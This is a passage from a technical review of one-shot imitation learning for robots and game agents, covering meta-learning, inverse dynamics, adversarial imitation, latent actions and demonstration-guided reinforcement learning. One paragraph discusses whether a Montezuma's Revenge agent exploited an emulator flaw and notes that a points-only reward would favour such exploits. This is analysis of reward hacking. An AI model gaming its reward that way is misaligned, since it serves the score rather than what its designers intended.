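In the 2017 placing data, each task has one held object and three containers, and its demonstrations differ only in where the containers are. As in block stacking, pairs of these demonstrations teach the policy to ignore position, but they don't teach it to distinguish "this bowl" from "any bowl".

Yu and colleagues also offer a statistical interpretation, in which the starting weights act as a prior belief about policies and the video as evidence:

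$$p(\phi \mid d^h, \theta) \propto p(\phi \mid \theta)\, e^{-\mathcal{L}_\psi(\phi,\, d^h)}$$

Gradient descent then approximately finds the single most probable φ. This is a form of inference, but it discards the alternatives. Even if two interpretations of a video were almost equally probable, the robot would end up with one set of weights and no indication that it should ask for clarification. Yu and colleagues warn that the method doesn't necessarily give well-calibrated probabilities.

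*One-Shot Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Compound Visuomotor Tasks* (2018) extends the method to longer tasks by splitting a video of a human demonstration into simple actions and adapting the policy to each in turn. It still assumes that new tasks share structure with the training tasks.

### Why later systems put the demonstration in the input

Dasari and Gupta (2020), in *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation*, argue that estimating a policy's parameters from one example is very difficult and prone to overfitting. They instead use a transformer, a network built around attention, which receives the demonstration video and the robot's current images. They tested it on 16 simulated tasks in which one type of robot arm demonstrates moving an object to a bin and another type must do the same. The transformer succeeded in 88.8% of trials, compared with 6.9% for domain-adaptive meta-learning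 and 13.3% for a variant of it with extra training signals.

Dasari was also an author of the 2018 paper, which makes a careless reimplementation less likely. But a recurrent network that received the demonstration as an input scored only 23.8%, so most of the gain must come from the transformer and its training losses rather than from conditioning on the demonstration. The comparison also tested new starting positions for familiar pairings of object and bin, whereas Yu and colleagues had tested new objects, so it doesn't show which approach handles unfamiliar objects better.

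Conditioning also has practical advantages, because developers can train the network without computing gradients of gradients and nobody has to choose a step size for a new task. Several recent vision-language-action models use conditioning. *See Once, Then Act* (2025) and *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) condition the model on a single demonstration video, while *ICI-VLA* (2026) supplies short robot demonstrations that match the current stage of the task and keeps all learned parameters fixed. *MoS-VLA*, by Zhao, Chinchali and colleagues (2025), falls between conditioning and gradient-based adaptation. Its policy is a weighted mixture of learned skills, and only the mixing weights are fitted to one demonstration. This requires no gradient updates, but it requires the demonstrator's actions.

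### Gradient steps in recent robot models

Gradient updates after training returned in 2026 under the name test-time training, but many of the new methods do not use demonstrations for these updates. *TTT-VLA* (2026) adjusts a small learned prompt using data from the robot's interaction with its surroundings. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares the images a model predicted with those the robot then recorded. Such updates are risky because a change to the policy affects the robot's next actions before anyone knows whether it was an improvement, as Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *VANE*. Their system tests each update against later observations before adopting it.

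*WAM-TTT* (2026) is much closer to the 2018 method. It starts from a model that predicts both future video frames and robot actions, and adds small networks whose weights can change after training. One gradient step on human video changes only these added weights. The step reduces the error in predicting the video, along with a second loss that makes the added networks store the video's contents. As in 2018, a training phase with paired human and robot demonstrations prepares the starting weights so that the step helps the robot. On a table-clearing task with ten trials per version, the system scored 100% with both the training phase and the gradient step, and 40% without the step. With the step but without the training phase it scored 9%, so adapting from unprepared weights was worse than not adapting. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) also learns the starting values of weights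 that change during use.

*Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) describes both systems as forms of memory, and the mathematics in *WAM-TTT* explains why. Suppose the added network is a single matrix that has to return a value *v*ᵢ when it receives a key *k*ᵢ, with one pair for each part of the video. Under a simplifying assumption about the keys, the best matrix is proportional to Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ. A query *q* from the robot's current images then returns

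$$\sum_i (k_i^\top q)\, v_i$$

which is a weighted sum over parts of the video, much like the soft attention in the block-stacking network. In this simple case, changing the weights and attending to the demonstration as an input are two ways of looking up the same information.

In practice, the gradient step and conditioning can perform differently. Across nine tasks in real homes, *WAM-TTT* reports average scores of 46.2% with the gradient step, 32.5% for the original model without human videos, and 7.1% when the model received the same videos as input. These scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks. The 7.1% figure is probably unfair to conditioning, because the original model had not been trained to use such videos. On one task, a stronger version of conditioning scored 50.0%, compared with 66.7% for the gradient step and 44.4% with no video.

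The system also adapts to a small batch of videos, not necessarily just one. All nine test tasks were part of the paired training, and the human training videos came from the same homes as the tests. The results therefore show a robot performing familiar tasks in rooms where only people had demonstrated them. *WAM-TTT* acknowledges that adaptation weakens as a new task becomes less like the training pairs, and that nobody has yet measured how different the task can be.

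## Learning from video that records no actions

Yu and colleagues' robot could learn a new task from a video of a person, but only because domain-adaptive meta-learning had already trained it on human videos paired with recorded robot commands. Most videos of people are not paired with robot commands. Researchers have three main ways to make up for the missing actions. They can infer each action from its visible effect, reward the robot for producing the same effects as the demonstrator, or train a network to learn codes for the actions in a video and later translate those codes into commands.

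### Working out the action from its effect

An inverse dynamics model takes two successive observations and estimates which action led from one to the other. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, train such a model before anyone demonstrates anything. A simulated robot acts at random and records its situation before each action (*s*ᵢ), the action (*a*ᵢ) and the situation afterwards (*s*ᵢ₊₁). Training then looks for the weights θ that make the recorded actions most probable:

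$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \prod_i p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, s_{i+1})$$

When a demonstration arrives, the model fills in the most probable action for each pair of neighbouring moments. Ordinary behavioural cloning does the rest.

Suppose a robot arm has made 1,000 random moves, and in 50 of them its gripper shifted two centimetres to the right. The command was "right" for 45 of those moves and "forward" for the other five, when the gripper slid along the edge of the shelf. If the gripper in a demonstration makes the same shift, the model assigns "right" a probability of 90%.

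That figure depends partly on how the robot explored. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid s, s') \propto P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi_{\text{explore}}(a \mid s)$$

where the first factor is the physics and the second is how often the robot tried action *a* in situation *s*. If a light squeeze and a hard squeeze leave the mug looking the same, the first factor is equal for both. The model's answer then depends only on which squeeze the robot tried more often, and tells us nothing about how hard the demonstrator gripped.

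Torabi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a legged robot run. On most of them, it did about as well as methods that had access to the demonstrator's actions. Two of those methods, which learn by trial and error, needed at least 40 times as many simulator steps to reach the same performance. However, the demonstrators were trained agents with the same bodies as the imitators. The inverse model works on features of the robot's own body, such as its arm position, which a video of a human hand doesn't contain.

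Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, avoided the difference in bodies by choosing a video game, Minecraft, in which people and software can use the same mouse and keyboard. The team, mostly at OpenAI, paid people to play while it recorded their inputs. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this data predicted keypresses with 90.6% accuracy in recordings it had not seen. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, and a policy learned to predict the labels:

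$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad \tilde a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

Here *ã*ₜ is the inferred action at step *t*. The inverse model (IDM) takes the whole clip as input, up to step *T*, whereas the policy gets only what has happened so far. Baker and colleagues point out that this makes the inverse model's task much easier. A policy has to infer the player's intent to predict the next keypress, but the inverse model has the frames that show the result. If the following frames show a tree trunk breaking, the player was holding down the attack button, whatever they wanted the wood for. The inverse model's labels therefore record what the player did, and any understanding of purpose has to come from the policy. To reach comparable accuracy, the inverse model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a policy cloned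 from the same dataset.

The policy learned to fell trees and saw planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then trained it further on videos of the early game, and after that with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal. The researchers set this goal by writing a reward, because the policy takes only past frames as input and nobody can ask it for a specific task, even by showing it a video of that task.

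### Rewarding the same effects

A robot can also imitate without ever estimating the demonstrator's actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, argue that the imitator's actions should have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator's, and needn't be the same actions. Their method, GAIfO, trains a policy π against a classifier *D*:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \sum_{s \to s'} \Big( \rho_\pi \ln D + \rho_E \ln (1 - D) \Big)$$

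The classifier takes a transition, meaning a situation *s* and the next one *s*′, and is trained to output a value near 1 if it came from the imitator and near 0 if it came from the demonstrator. The sum runs over all transitions, and ρ_π and ρ_E are each transition's share of the imitator's and the demonstrator's behaviour. The imitator's reward is −ln *D*, which is high when the classifier classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. The classifier and the imitator train in alternation.

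For a fixed policy, the best possible classifier outputs *D*, the robot's share of each kind of transition. Suppose "mug rises from the shelf" makes up 20% of the transitions in the demonstration and 5% of those in the robot's attempts. Then *D* = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2, and the reward is 1.61. If the robot hovers above the shelf 30% of the time and the demonstrator did so 10% of the time, *D* = 0.75 and the reward for hovering is 0.29. The policy therefore learns to hover less and lift more. When the proportions match, *D* is 0.5 for every transition, and changing the policy no longer increases the reward.

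In simulated walking and hopping, GAIfO clearly outperformed behavioural cloning from inferred actions. Torabi and colleagues suspect compounding error, because the cloned policies drifted off course early and never began walking. GAIfO practises in the environment during training, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. It performed about as well as a related method that receives the demonstrator's actions. But it has to practise again for every new task, which is slow on a real robot and may break things.

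The classifier can also rely on differences irrelevant to the task. If the demonstration shows a human hand and the robot's camera shows a metal gripper, a classifier working from images can separate them perfectly without using any information about the mug. A change of viewpoint has the same effect. Even with a perfect description of the scene, the robot's body may be unable to make some of the demonstrator's transitions. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), most earlier methods of this type assume that it can make all of them. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) drops this assumption. It uses the robot's own experience to estimate how feasible each demonstrated transition is, and weights the classifier's training accordingly.

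With only one demonstration, matching transitions also comes close to treating the task as reproducing the recording exactly. If the coaster has moved to the far end of the table, a robot that puts the mug on it produces transitions that never occurred in the recording. A classifier that sees the mug's coordinates would learn to label those transitions as the robot's rather than the demonstrator's, and the reward would encourage the robot to move the mug towards the coaster's old position.

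### Inventing codes for the actions

Both approaches above need the robot to act, or people to record their actions, before the video becomes useful. Latent-action methods start with the video alone. One network, *g*, looks at two successive frames and summarises the change between them as a code *z*ₜ. Another, *f*, has to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

$$z_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \min_{f,\,g} \sum_t \lVert o_{t+1} - f(o_t, z_t) \rVert^2$$

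If the code could hold unlimited information, *g* would copy the whole next frame into it. Designers therefore restrict it, for instance to one of eight values. They hope that the most useful thing to store in so little space is what the person in the video did. A policy can then learn to predict codes from frames, and the translation from codes to actions, *a*ₜ = *h*(*o*ₜ, *z*ₜ), is learned from a modest amount of labelled robot data. For example, if code 3 coincides with the command "left" in 46 of 50 labelled steps, *h* learns to turn a 3 into "left".

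An early method of this type is ILPO (imitating latent policies from observation), by Ashley Edwards and colleagues. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) groups it with methods that learn to predict the next state. According to Baker and colleagues, ILPO first learns a policy over latent actions from unlabelled demonstrations, then uses a little interaction with the environment to map those latent actions to real ones. The later systems LAPO and LAPA also learn latent actions from video before connecting them to real actions.

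The formula does not require a code to describe an action. For example, a video might show a hand moving left or right, which changes 100 pixels, in front of a curtain swinging left or right, which changes 900. A code with only two values can give *f* the direction of the hand or the curtain, but not both. Storing the curtain's direction reduces the error more, so training favours a code for the curtain. The policy then learns to predict the curtain, and no amount of labelled data can translate "curtain left" into a useful arm command. A larger set of codes can represent the hand as well, but then the labelled data must also show which part of the code to ignore.

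Camera movement causes the same trouble because it changes nearly every pixel. Conversely, *g* can't encode a change in force, such as a firmer grip, if the image stays the same.

### A robot that follows a sequence of pictures

In *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (2018), Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues built on inverse dynamics to make a robot follow a single demonstration that consists only of images. They call this "zero-shot" because the robot never sees an expert's actions, though it does receive one demonstration of the new task. Unlike the block-stacking and gradient-step systems, their robot sees no demonstrations during training. It explores by itself, and each image it reaches is used as a goal for the actions that came before it.

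From this experience it learns a policy, *a* = π(*x*, *x*_g), that takes the current image and a goal image and outputs actions leading from one to the other. A second network, the goal recogniser, predicts whether the robot has reached the goal. It trains on pairs of images from the same exploration, in which those only a few actions apart are labelled as close. To imitate, the robot takes the first image in the demonstration as its goal and acts until the recogniser detects that it has reached the goal or time runs out. Then it moves on to the next image.

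Training has to account for different actions that can have the same visible effect. When a wheeled robot is wedged in a corner, its camera records the same wall whether it tries to turn or drive forward. If the robot drove forward during exploration, training an ordinary inverse model counts "turn" as a mistake. The problem grows with longer stretches of movement because more sequences of actions can connect the same two images.

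Pathak and colleagues respond with a forward-consistency loss. They train a forward model *f*, which predicts the next image from the current image and an action, and use it to compare the consequences of actions. For a single step, with *a*ₜ the action taken during exploration and *â*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁) the policy's choice, the full training loss is

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t, \hat a_t) \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}(a_t, \hat a_t)$$

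The first term trains the forward model on what really happened. The term weighted by λ is the consistency loss, which is small if the policy's action would have produced the same image. In the corner, it is close to zero for both turning and driving forward. The last term is the ordinary penalty for choosing a different action. Because Pathak and colleagues keep this last term, their loss reduces the penalty for an action with the same result but does not remove it, although they write that such an action goes unpenalised.

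Judging actions by their visible results makes sense when the robot is stuck in a corner, but it would make less sense when the robot is picking up an egg, because a gentle grip and a crushing one can look alike until the shell breaks.

In the rope experiments, a two-armed Baxter robot first made about 60,000 random moves, each time picking up a rope at one point and putting it down elsewhere. It had never made a knot. A person then tied one, and the robot received pictures of the rope at each stage. It tied the knot in 60% of attempts, compared with 36% for a plain inverse model and 44% for a version that trained a forward model without using it to judge actions. Each figure has a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points, so the advantage over the plain inverse model is fairly convincing, but the 16-point advantage over the other version, which isolates the effect of the consistency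 loss, could be chance.

The navigation experiments used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had collected 230,000 steps of experience on two floors of a university building. On a floor it had never visited, the robot received one picture of a goal in the same room and started out facing away from that goal. It reached the goal in 6 of 8 runs, compared with 4 without the consistency loss and none with the plain inverse model. The robot turned on the spot until something from the picture came into view, although nobody had trained it to search.

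For more distant goals, the researchers gave the robot every fifth image from a demonstrated route as a landmark. They measured the share of these landmarks that the robot reached in three runs of each route.

| Route | Without the consistency loss | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 65%, 90%, 100% | 100%, 60%, 100% |
| Loop | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 100% |

The two versions performed almost equally in the maze (averages of 85% and 87%), so the evidence for the new loss comes from two successful runs of the loop. Both versions failed in three more attempts at the loop under very different lighting.

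The robot's skills also depend on what it encountered while exploring. The TurtleBot had rarely passed between rooms, and it couldn't reach a goal in another room without intermediate pictures. In a simulated maze game, Pathak and colleagues compared random exploration with curiosity-driven exploration, which favours the unfamiliar. On a new map with new textures, the version that predicted image features instead of pixels covered a median of 47.1% of a demonstrated path after curiosity-driven exploration and 39.1% after random exploration.

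In this design, the expert's role is "only to communicate the goals". The robot treats every picture in the sequence as something to reproduce, so it does not work out these goals itself. Torabi and colleagues describe the approach as following one demonstration exactly, in contrast to learning a task from several. Skipping four pictures out of five gives the robot some freedom in how it gets from one remaining picture to the next, but a person decides how many to skip. If the coaster had moved since the demonstration, the robot would still try to recreate the arrangement shown in the pictures. It could not tell that the mug's position relative to the coaster mattered and their position on the table did not.

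Pathak and colleagues also name the viewpoint as a limitation. The demonstration has to come from the robot's own perspective, so the robot cannot yet learn a route by watching someone else walk it.

### From a human hand to a robot hand

*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) bridges the difference in bodies more explicitly, by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions from ordinary colour video, including clips from the internet. Existing vision models estimate the shape and position of the hand and of one object throughout the clip. A search in a physics simulator then tries many commands for a multi-fingered robot hand and keeps those that move the object as it moves in the video. The search thus recovers actions from the video, as an inverse dynamics model would.

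Video doesn't show forces, and it doesn't reliably show contact. A finger in front of a cup may be touching it or just blocking the view of part of it. The search therefore has to find a workable grip by itself, and three additions help. Before the motion begins, the simulator holds the object in place while the robot hand adjusts its grasp. Random pushes during the search eliminate grips that would fail under a slight disturbance, such as balancing the object on the fingertips. A penalty also applies whenever the object should be in the hand, or resting on a surface, but isn't.

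The method reproduced the object's motion in 71% of 655 reconstructed clips, compared with 25% for the previous best method. Almost all of the gain came from letting the method adjust the grasp. A clip counts as a success if the object's average deviation from the reference is within 10 centimetres and about 29 degrees. That is precise enough to show that the hand kept hold of a mug, but a 10-centimetre error could still put the mug beside the coaster instead of on it.

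Paliwal and colleagues then replayed ten motions, including whisking, pouring and hammering, on a pair of real robot arms, after aligning each starting position by hand. The replays show that such motions can work on hardware, but not how often they do. Each motion is fixed rather than generated by a policy, so it would miss an object that had moved. The researchers present the motions as data that other systems could learn from.

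They surveyed 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that its makers had already selected for hands touching objects. Only 187 showed meaningful handling of an object, and only 83 (4%) passed all the checks for reconstruction. The method also assumes rigid objects and leaves out the rest of the scene. Paliwal and colleagues note that leaving out the scene loses part of the person's intention, which shows in how the hand interacts with its surroundings as well as with the object. In the mug video, the method would omit the shelf edge and the coaster, which provide the evidence for two of the four readings.

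One way to avoid reconstruction is to measure the hands during filming. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of first-person video, along with the position of every finger joint, across 194 tabletop tasks. The recordings capture how the hands moved, but still not how hard they pressed.

### Hours of video beforehand, or one video of the task

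Much of the recent work on human video uses it for pretraining, the general training a robot gets before it learns any particular job. Learning a new task from one video is a different problem. *HandMimicX* (2026) makes the same distinction between models pretrained on large collections of human video and its own approach, in which a robot learns a skill by trial and error from a single human video. It also cites a finding from pretraining research that errors in predicting hand movements fall steadily as the amount of video grows, and that these errors correlate with how well a real robot performs.

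*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Swiss company mimic robotics and the carmaker BMW, shows the benefits and limits of pretraining. The researchers collected 295.8 hours of recordings of 31 factory tasks. People wearing cameras recorded 76.8 of those hours while doing the work by hand, without action data, and the rest came from teleoperated robots. To build their system, FLUX-mimic, the researchers took a video model already trained on millions of hours of general footage and trained it further on the factory recordings.

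They then added a network that produces robot commands. It reads the video model's internal values, which represent how the scene is likely to change, so the system doesn't have to generate a finished video before it acts. Training on teleoperated demonstrations combines two errors with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}$$

In one test, the robot had to pick soft foam covers out of a bin and place them in a row of slots. Chisari and colleagues gave three systems the same demonstrations and ran each system 40 times for each amount of demonstration data. One comparison system was π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model whose published pretraining contained no factory tasks. The other was a smaller policy that used a ready-made image encoder but was otherwise trained only on this task.

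| Demonstrations of the task | FLUX-mimic | π₀.₅ | Single-task policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 32 hours | 92.5% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

With two hours of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 31 of 40 trials (77.5%), and with eight hours it succeeded in 95% of trials. Predicting video during the final training also seems to help. In a separate comparison, the system completed the task in 20 of 20 trials when its loss included the video error and in 13 of 20 when it did not.

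The benefit varied by robot. With dexterous hands, FLUX-mimic averaged 82.8% across four tasks and π₀.₅ averaged 27.6%, but with simple two-finger grippers both averaged 60% across two tasks. Chisari and colleagues suggest that π₀.₅ did better with grippers because most of its pretraining data came from robots with similar ones.

Two hours is little for a factory robot, but far more than one demonstration. The teleoperated recordings in the collection last about 20 seconds on average, so two hours would hold roughly 370 of that length. The foam-cover task was also part of the video pretraining, so the system had already seen the job many times before those two hours began. *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) points out that it is still unknown how much practice the system would need for a job it had never seen. The experiments also do not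 show how much the 77 hours of human footage contributed, since no version of FLUX-mimic was trained without them.

FLUX-mimic received each task as a written instruction, so it also didn't have to infer the goal from a video. The instruction for the foam covers specified the row, the direction in which to fill it and which side should face down. Pretraining taught the robot more about how soft parts move when a hand picks them up, but a person still had to state the goal in writing.

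## Trial and error guided by one demonstration

A system that practises a task before being evaluated can receive its goal as a score to increase, instead of as a written instruction like FLUX-mimic's. This is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. One demonstration can show the system where to find a reward that somebody has already defined, or it can serve as the reward. In 2018, one team used the first approach and another used the second, both with the same video game.

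### Starting next to the key

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. To earn the first points, the player has to reach a key by going down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. If random button presses had a one-in-ten chance of completing each of these five stages, the chance of completing all five would be one in 100,000. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, so a learner that depends on reward has almost nothing to learn from.

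Salimans and Chen recorded one 15-minute game and saved its state at every moment. Their agent begins each attempt from one of these saved states, at first near the end of the recording. To learn to get the first key, for example, the agent would start right in front of it, where a single jump is enough. Once it had learned the jump, it would start halfway up the ladder, then before the skull, then on the rope. The starting point moves earlier when at least 20% of attempts match or beat the demonstrator's points for the rest of the game. At each stage the agent has to discover only a short new stretch by chance, because it can already play what follows.

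A toy problem shows how much this saves. An agent walks along a cliff of *N* positions. At each one, one action takes it forward and the other makes it fall, and only the far end gives a reward. Random walking takes on the order of 2^*N* steps to succeed once, about a million for *N* = 20. An agent that starts *k* positions from the end needs about *k* steps per attempt, and it has to learn one new choice for each *k*. The total therefore grows as

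$$1 + 2 + \dots + N \approx \frac{N^2}{2}$$

which is 200 for *N* = 20, multiplied by the number of attempts each choice takes. Salimans and Chen measured this quadratic growth in their experiments. In the earlier blog post, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the company had called the growth linear, which overlooks the increasing length of the attempts.

Success depends only on the game score, and the agent gets no credit for pressing the same buttons as the demonstrator. The demonstration provides starting points for the agent's attempts and a score to match. Its recorded actions only fill the network's short-term memory before an attempt, and the training update leaves them out.

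After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. Much of its play followed the demonstration, but it picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappeared partway through the game, which had not happened in the demonstration.

OpenAI has given two explanations for the key. *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes published with the code, describes the agent as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", the software that imitates the game console. The December 2018 paper instead describes a feature of the game that the researchers hadn't known about: the key returns after enough time. The later version is more specific and looks like a correction, so the episode is weak evidence of an agent exploiting a software bug. But the training method would have rewarded exploiting a bug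 just as readily, because the reward depends only on points, not on what the demonstrator would consider fair.

The result was also fragile. When the game repeated the agent's previous action with 25% probability at every frame, the average score fell to 10,000. Human players also do worse under such disturbances, though Salimans and Chen's impression is that their performance drops less. Some training runs never succeeded, and the method did not match the demonstrator on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

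In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) later did without the human player. Their program records the places it has reached, returns to them and explores further from there. The best routes it finds can then replace the demonstration in Salimans and Chen's backward training. Since the program's own exploration can replace the recording, the agent was evidently not learning from the recording what anyone wanted. To teach a robot from the mug video with the backward method, somebody would first have to write a rule that awards points for a mug on a coaster, or for any cup on a coaster. That rule would determine which reading of the video was correct, and the video would only make the points easier to reach.

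Backward training also requires resetting the world to an arbitrary earlier state, which is easy in a game but hard with a real mug in mid-air. Robotics researchers therefore use it in simulation. *DiscoDemo* (2026) applies it to 20 demonstrations at once and moves a starting point back when nine of the last ten attempts from it have succeeded. However, *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) reports better results on two small problems with interpolated starting states than with a curriculum that worked backwards from the goal.

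### A YouTube video as a trail of checkpoints

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) had videos of people playing, but no saved game states, button presses or scores from the demonstrator. The videos had different colours and picture sizes from the agent's version of the game, so the researchers needed a way to recognise that two pictures show the same moment even if few of their pixels match.

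Their solution is an embedding, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. They train it on a task that needs no labels: given two frames from one video, the network estimates how far apart in time they are, choosing among six intervals from zero to 200 frames. It does better if it represents things that change as the game progresses, such as the player's position or the items collected. A second task pairs frames with snippets of the soundtrack. The game plays a distinctive sound when the player picks up a key, and the network put more emphasis on keys when it was also trained on this task.

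Three videos per game train the embedding, and one additional video becomes the demonstration. Aytar and colleagues place a checkpoint at every 16th frame, roughly one per second, and reward the agent for reaching a similar picture:

$$s = \bar\phi(x) \cdot \bar\phi(c), \qquad r = 0.5 \ \text{ when } s > 0.5, \ \text{ and } r = 0 \text{ when it is not}$$

Here *x* is the agent's current picture, *c* is the picture at the checkpoint, and φ̄ is the embedding, centred and scaled so that the similarity *s* is 1 for a perfect match. The agent must reach the checkpoints in order, although it may skip one. Because the next reward is always about a second of play away, the agent no longer has to wait for the first key to find out whether it is making progress.

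The researchers trained one agent on this reward alone and another on the sum of this reward and the game's points. The table gives average game scores over 200 games.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human player | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Agent rewarded for checkpoints only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Agent rewarded for checkpoints and points | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

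An agent with no video scored nothing in the first two games. Checkpoints that compared raw pixels didn't help in those games, so the embedding is essential. Salimans and Chen's score of 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge is higher than either agent's, though they note that there is no standard way to evaluate play in this setting.

The video alone defines success for the agent in the middle row. The agent scored well because the person in the video was trying to score well. Every checkpoint is worth the same 0.5, whether the player is collecting a key or taking a pointless detour. A video of aimless wandering would have trained the agent to wander. Aytar and colleagues describe their method as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, but this reward does not separate the player's aim from the route. The agent does improve on details between checkpoints, such as when to jump over an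 enemy.

Adding the game's points to the agent's reward raised the score by more than half in Montezuma's Revenge and by less than 1% in Private Eye. The available Private Eye videos all show scores between 101,500 and 101,800. An agent that followed one of them closely would already score nearly as high as it could with the game's points added.

### An hour of practice on a real robot

A robot arm can't practise for billions of frames as game agents can. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) reduces the practice to about an hour per task by using one demonstration in several ways. The demonstration contains camera images and the robot's commands, and the robot consults it at every step.

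To find its place in the demonstration, the robot first looks up the five recorded images most similar to its current camera image. It searches the recording only up to the latest of these, comparing its own last five images with stretches of the recording and allowing for differences in speed. It takes the end of the best-matching stretch as its estimated position in the task.

For the first 1,000 or so steps of practice, the robot simply executes the recorded command from that position. Some of these attempts succeed even though the arm began somewhere new, and the system saves them. After that, a learned policy takes control and receives a reward at every step:

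$$r = -\frac{1}{H+1}\, d(\text{recent images},\ \text{matching stretch of the demonstration})$$

The distance *d* is the sum of the differences between matched images, and *H* + 1 is the number of recent images, here five. Behavioural cloning on the demonstration and the saved successes keeps the policy steady at first, but the weight on cloning declines to zero during training.

Zhang and colleagues tested a Franka Panda arm on reaching a target, inserting a plug into a cup and opening a box. Reaching and box opening each took about 40 minutes of practice, and plug insertion took about an hour. They claim over 75% success on these tasks when both the arm's starting position and the target vary. The table gives the averages, with 20 trials per task in each column.

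| Method | Target where it was in the demonstration | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning of the demonstration | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Cloning of the demonstration and saved successes | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| ReGIL | 96.7% | 80.0% |

The targets moved only sideways, by at most 4.5 centimetres for the cup and 14 for the reaching target. The saved successes clearly help. The evidence for the reward is weaker, because the difference between 68.3% and 80.0% is only 7 trials out of 60, and Zhang and colleagues' test gives *p* = 0.144. In simulation, however, the reward phase did improve on cloning the saved successes.

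Zhang and colleagues note that an exact replay of the demonstration would earn the maximum reward at every step. If the cup has moved, a correct insertion no longer looks like the recording and earns less, so the reward alone favours the "at this spot" reading of the demonstration. The saved successes counter this bias, because the system keeps an attempt only if it meets a separate success condition. For the plug, the researchers counted an attempt as successful when the bottom of the plug was inside the cup, so the information that the cup mattered came from them and not from the recording.

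### Practising on other tasks beforehand

ReGIL needs a new round of practice for every new demonstration. The alternative is to practise on many tasks in advance, so that the system can follow a new demonstration immediately. *Deep Demonstration Tracing* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy this way so that it can cope with changes after the demonstration. In one example, a driver shows the way to a parking space, and later a truck blocks the route. The car should go around the truck and rejoin the demonstrated path further on.

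During training, the policy receives a demonstration of one task, acts in a simulator and earns

$$R(s,a) = W(s,a) + \alpha R_\omega(s,a)$$

where *W* measures how closely action *a* in situation *s* follows the demonstration, *R*_ω rewards finishing task ω, and α sets the balance between them. Practice takes the policy into situations that no demonstration contains. If a robot drops a block, a policy trained by behavioural cloning may carry on without it, whereas the practised policy goes back and picks it up. The second term matters here, since retrieving a dropped block is a departure from the recording that still serves the task.

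Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), giving their agents no reward for resembling the demonstrator. Each agent moves through a simulated landscape with several coloured spheres. Every episode has a secret cyclic order for visiting them, and the agent gains a point for entering the correct next sphere and loses one for entering a wrong sphere. Either direction around the cycle counts, so with five spheres a random choice of order is right one time in twelve. The agent isn't told the order but can learn it by watching another player, a scripted bot that knows it, and its only incentive to watch is to earn more points.

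The agent can see the bot but doesn't receive its actions. With *expert dropout*, the bot becomes invisible and visible again at random moments during an episode. An agent that only follows the bot stops earning points whenever the bot disappears, so training favours agents that remember the demonstrated order.

Another addition, the *attention loss*, trains the agent's network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. Without this loss, the agent ignored the bot and scored zero. The network needs the bot's true position only during training.

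The third addition is an adaptive curriculum. Training starts in small, flat worlds and gradually allows larger and bumpier ones with more obstacles. To decide when to do this, the researchers measure how much the agent gains from the expert:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

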